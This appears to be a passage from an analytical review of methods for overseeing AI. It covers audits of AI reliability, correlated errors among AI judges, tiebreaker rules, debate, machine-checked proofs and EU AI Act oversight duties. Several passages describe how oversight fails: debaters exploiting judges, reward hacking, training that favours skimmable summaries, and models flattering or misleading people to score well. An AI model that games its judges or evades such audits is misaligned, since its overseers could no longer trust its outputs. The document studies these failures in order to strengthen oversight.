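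The evidence that people lose skill varies in quality. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies from several fields that report weaker skills, less critical thinking and reduced vigilance after sustained use of AI. They also rely on developers' accounts of their own work and on early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who use language models to write essays, but reduced connectivity does not show that those people have become worse at catching errors. In a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, described in HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*, some feared losing the deeper skills they need to write and check code, though their fears do not show how much skill they had lost.

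Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow and authorise as they happen. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. People may well learn where a particular agent tends to go wrong, but much of that knowledge could be out of date once the developer replaces the model.

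Another objection is that training on people's preferences will make agents safe enough to need little oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that such training depends on the same human abilities that are declining. A tired overseer may approve a plan because its summary is fluent and easy to skim. If the developer treats that approval as a sign of success, training will favour plans with even more fluent and skimmable summaries, which will encourage overseers to look less closely still.

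In the running case, a ten-point loss of skill would halve how strongly the evaluator's feedback favours the truth when they judge alone. If their own reliability falls from 70% to 60%, the difference in reward between correct and wrong answers falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

An evaluator who mostly defers might never notice that they have lost skill. If they adopt the AI's answer on nine claims in ten, the same loss of skill lowers their overall accuracy only from 88% to 87%, but it halves the reward difference, from 0.04 to 0.02. An employer could check their accuracy every month and see almost no change. The loss would become obvious only if the evaluator had to judge without the AI, or if the AI became less reliable and they could no longer tell.

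## Ways to gain from the AI's reliability and keep a check

An employer who worries that its evaluators have lost the ability to check the AI can have some of them judge without it, much as the hospital's assessors did. The employer can also use their verdicts to check whether the AI is still reliable.

### Auditing a random sample

Suppose a company approves whatever the AI answers, so its verdicts are right 90% of the time. For an *audit*, it draws a random sample of the claims and gives them to people who are right 70% of the time and haven't seen the AI's answers. It then counts how often auditor and AI disagree, which happens when exactly one of them is wrong. If the AI's reliability is *r* and the errors are independent, they disagree on a share

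0.3*r* + 0.7(1 − *r*) = 0.7 − 0.4*r*

of the claims. That is 34% if the AI is right 90% of the time and 50% if it has sunk to guessing. The company doesn't need to know the right answer to any of the claims, so this is a fairly cheap way to provide the continuing reliability checks that Lange asks for.

In a sample of 100 claims, chance typically moves the 34% disagreement rate by about 4.7 points, its standard error (√(0.34 × 0.66/100)). The 16-point gap between 34% and 50% is about 3.4 standard errors. If the company raises an alarm whenever disagreement passes 42%, about one time in twenty it will raise a false alarm, and it will miss a collapse to guessing about as often. Detecting smaller declines takes much larger samples, because halving the difference quadruples the number of claims needed.

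| AI's reliability falls from 90% to | Disagreement rises from 34% to | Audited claims for the same separation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100 |
| 70% | 42% | 400 |
| 80% | 38% | 1,600 |
| 85% | 36% | 6,400 |

Better auditors need to check fewer claims. If they are right 95% of the time, a fall in the AI's accuracy from 90% to 80% raises their rate of disagreement with it from 14% to 23%, and about 170 claims are enough to detect the change. It would be worth paying such an auditor up to nine times as much per judgment.

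Disagreement also rises if the auditors get worse. If their reliability falls to 60% while the AI's stays at 90%, they will disagree with it on 42% of claims, the same rate as if the AI's reliability had fallen to 70%. The company can tell which has happened by slipping in some claims that it already knows to be true or false.

Audits are weakest against errors concentrated in a small part of the work. Suppose the AI starts getting every claim about one supplier wrong, and that supplier accounts for 1% of claims. Overall disagreement rises by about a third of a percentage point, and the company would need to audit some 200,000 claims to detect the change as clearly. But if it suspected that supplier and audited 20 of its claims, disagreement of around 70% would show up just as clearly. A random sample should therefore come with smaller samples from areas where someone would gain from the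 AI's errors.

An audit also leaves most errors in place. If the company audits one claim in a hundred, at least 99% of the AI's mistakes go through on average. But the audit can show that the company should stop relying on the AI, and it gives a developer independent verdicts to train on.

### When auditors share the AI's mistakes

Suppose the AI's reliability falls from 90% to 80% because it has learned some of the auditors' misconceptions. Before the change, the AI was right and the auditors were wrong on 27 of every hundred claims. The AI now makes the auditors' mistake on ten of those 27, so disagreement falls from 34% to 24%, and the audit seems to show an improvement. Training on approval could produce this kind of decline, which is a reason to choose auditors who didn't supply the AI's training feedback.

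Since 1,600 human judgments are expensive, a company may prefer to use a second AI as the auditor. If the second AI were also 90% reliable and its errors were independent of the first AI's, it would object to 90 of every 100 errors the first AI made. If their errors had the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured among three leading models, it would object to only about 40. The human auditors would object to 70, but they would also reject 270 of every 900 correct answers, compared with about 40 for the second AI with correlated errors.

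AI judges also favour models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured two models' similarity by how much more often they give the same answers than independent models of the same accuracy would. They then had nine AI judges mark other models' answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

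Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that their mistakes became more alike as capability rose, even between models from different developers. Those models are now old, but newer work on correlated errors suggests the same pattern. Kim and colleagues also found more overlap among models that share a developer or architecture, but buying a model from another company may not reduce the overlap much. On one set of comparisons in Hossain and colleagues' study, the errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the errors stayed correlated when the researchers moved to each vendor's higher tier.

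More AI judges soon stop adding much. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, Hossain and colleagues estimate that they carry as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. Its correlation was 0.21, which made it worth about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five, and at 0.56 they would be worth fewer than two.

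A company that lets ten AI judges vote on 100 audited claims should count 100 observations, not 1,000, because votes on the same claim are not independent. Hossain and colleagues compared two sets of responses on many resampled panels of 100 items. On one type of task, 28% of the panels showed a significant difference only if one wrongly treated every vote as independent.

Goel and colleagues also have some evidence that a model learns more from a supervisor whose mistakes differ from its own. They trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had been fitted to the task. The larger models ended up 3.3 points more accurate than their supervisors on average, and they gained more when the two had made less similar mistakes. This is only a correlation, but it fits the independence view's claim that a less reliable judge can be worth learning from.

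### Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's answer

Evaluators can partly audit the AI themselves by writing down their own answer before they see the AI's. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) uses this method in quiz contests. The human team agrees on a guess, sees what its AI teammates suggest, and then gives a final answer, so the researchers can measure what the AI changed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes something similar for accountants, who would record an estimate, their main evidence and their confidence before seeing the AI's output. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or just make people stick to their own mistakes.

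The evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research in which withholding the AI's recommendation, or making people commit to a judgment first, reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. But three broadly similar interventions failed to reduce bias in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already made their own assessments still moved about halfway to the AI's on average, and apparently further under time pressure. Recchia and colleagues' participants also gave a first estimate but still grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

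It is also unclear whether seeing the evidence before the AI's answer teaches people to judge better. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study that assigned 552 US adults to see an AI's answer first, to see the evidence first, or to practise with sources. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new health claims without the AI's answers. Those who had seen the evidence first did no better than those who had seen the answer first, and possibly slightly worse (p = 0.052). The AI's answers were always correct, though, so the study doesn't show which method helps people catch mistakes.

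It may not matter much if evaluators defer to the AI after seeing its answer, as long as someone keeps a record of their first judgment. Evaluators can certify that judgment as their own whatever they come to believe, and the developer can train on it. But evaluators who know they will soon see the AI's answer may put little effort into their first judgment. Paying them for its accuracy would help on claims that someone can check.

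*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a way to use the first judgment without asking anyone to weigh the AI's advice. A person and an AI judge separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The researchers applied this rule to more than 41,000 existing human judgments from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrests. The rule beat showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points on average.

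The table shows how the rule would work in the running case if the two people err independently of each other and of the AI.

| Arrangement | Accuracy of the final verdicts | AI's errors rejected | Reward difference between correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator judges alone | 70% | 70% | 0.40 |
| One evaluator defers on 84% of claims | 87% | 11% | 0.06 |
| Two evaluators, the second only as a tiebreaker | 87% | 49% | 0.40 |
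| One evaluator adopts every answer | 90% | 0% | 0 |

The tiebreaker rule is nearly as accurate as adopting every answer, and its verdicts favour correct answers as strongly as those of an evaluator who judges alone. It requires a second person's judgment on 34% of claims (22% to 49% across Berger and colleagues' datasets). That seems worthwhile wherever an error would matter much more than that person's time.

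Real tiebreakers do less well, because claims that fool an AI often fool people too. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. At that rate, the rule would catch a third of the AI's errors in the running case, and the reward difference would fall to 0.24. People who saw the AI's advice kept their own correct answer in 80% of such cases. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while tiebreakers sided with it 71% of the time. The rule was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. The result is therefore better evidence that independent judgments improve accuracy than that they catch errors.

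The rule also depends on evaluators having some ability to do the task themselves. It did worse than AI advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task on which people working alone were right only 51% of the time.

### Debate between AIs

In *debate*, a method that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. The debaters are usually copies of the same model, so knowing that the AI is reliable doesn't help the judge choose between them, and the judge has to weigh the arguments. Supporters hope that lies will be harder to defend than to expose, because each debater gains by pointing out the other's mistakes.

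Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this on 507 people in five experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). The debates were about little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued, one for a true statement and the other for a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

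Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, where judges questioned a single AI that argued for an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. But judges who guessed at random would have been right half the time, so more than half of the gain from debate only brought them up to the level of guessing. The single AI also argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so the experiment doesn't show that debate, with 57.6% accuracy, does better than deferring to an AI that is right 90% of the time.

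The result looks more useful for training feedback. An evaluator who is right 41.3% of the time gives wrong answers 0.17 more reward on average than correct ones, while one who is right 57.6% of the time gives correct answers 0.15 more. If the result holds up in larger studies, debate could help on topics where an evaluator's independent judgment does harm.

Some ways of combining judges improved accuracy. Small groups that voted after the debate, giving more weight to confident members, went from 45.8% to 65.3% correct, while group discussion added nothing. Judgments made with at least 85% confidence after the debate were right 75% of the time, but they were little more than a quarter of the total.

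AI judges benefited much less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. For most other models, it made no significant difference when the researchers hadn't given them false beliefs. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones. More varied panels reversed this pattern, which further supports using judges who make different mistakes.

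A debater trained to win may learn to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training with debate reduced one kind of cheating, but predicts that debaters will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict what they can do. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even in an honest debate, the judge may reach the right answer but adopt an interpretation of the evidence that a debater chose for its own purposes, which could then influence later judgments.

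Debate also does not remove the gap in ability between judge and AI. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate was the most successful of the four at a fixed gap in ability, but overseers did worse in all four as the system they oversaw grew stronger.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Debate still relies on a judge's sense of which argument is better. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead has a person accept an AI's claim only if it passes a series of checks, with known limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check wrongly. If these limits are 25% and 5%, a false claim gets through one check at most 30% of the time, and through five independent checks at most 0.3⁵, or about one time in 400. The person doesn't need to judge whether the AI is honest.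 But someone has to establish the two limits, and five checks may give no more protection than one if the person misunderstands them all in the same way.

In mathematics, a computer can check a proof if the theorem and proof are written in a formal language such as Lean. A small program tests whether every step follows by fixed rules. The result is the same whoever wrote the proof, so an AI's confident tone or good reputation doesn't affect it.

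In October 2026, OpenAI published mathematical manuscripts by one of its models, some with formal proofs and some without. Readers can accept the formalised results without knowing the model's record. To accept the others, they need a mathematician to check the argument or a reason to trust the model. As with any record on checkable questions, the model's success with the formalised results is only limited evidence about the rest.

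Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means what the reader thinks it means. For example, a theorem about every number with some property is trivially true if, because of a slip in the definition, no number has that property. If the AI also translated the theorem into Lean, a reader who doesn't check the translation is still deferring to the AI. But a ten-line statement is much easier to check than a hundred-page proof. The larger limitation is that most of what evaluators judge, such as whether a contract is enforceable, has no formal statement to prove.

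### Standards set outside the AI's influence

Political questions don't even have an agreed answer. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares an AI's influence with that of *deliberative polls*. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses proposals in small groups and questions competing experts, and the organisers measure opinions before and after. This comparison makes the informed-judgment test measurable. The polls took place between 2019 and 2023, so the AI systems in the study did not influence the standard.

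The researchers had 4,088 people in the United States talk to one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed policies from a set of 65 proposals, and the rest talked about travel. Opinions on the proposals tended to shift in the same direction as they had in the polls, but only among people who had discussed them. The six models had similar effects, although participants rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

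Unlike the polls, the conversations didn't bring the average views of Democrats and Republicans closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, though they didn't test this.

The researchers warn developers not to use the benchmark as a training target. If developers rewarded an AI for matching deliberative polls, it could learn which way opinion had moved on each proposal and push people that way with flattery or misleading claims. A high score would then no longer show that its influence resembled deliberation. An AI might also have good reason to differ from a poll, for instance if it knew something the citizens hadn't heard. The polls themselves depend on the experts who choose the briefing material. They also go out of date, which is partly why the researchers left out immigration.

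### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and can override that output. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

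Awareness may not help much, since it didn't help Recchia and colleagues' participants, who knew that GPT-4 was sometimes wrong. Article 14 requires more when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. In most such cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But both start from the match the system proposed, so they may still repeat its mistakes.
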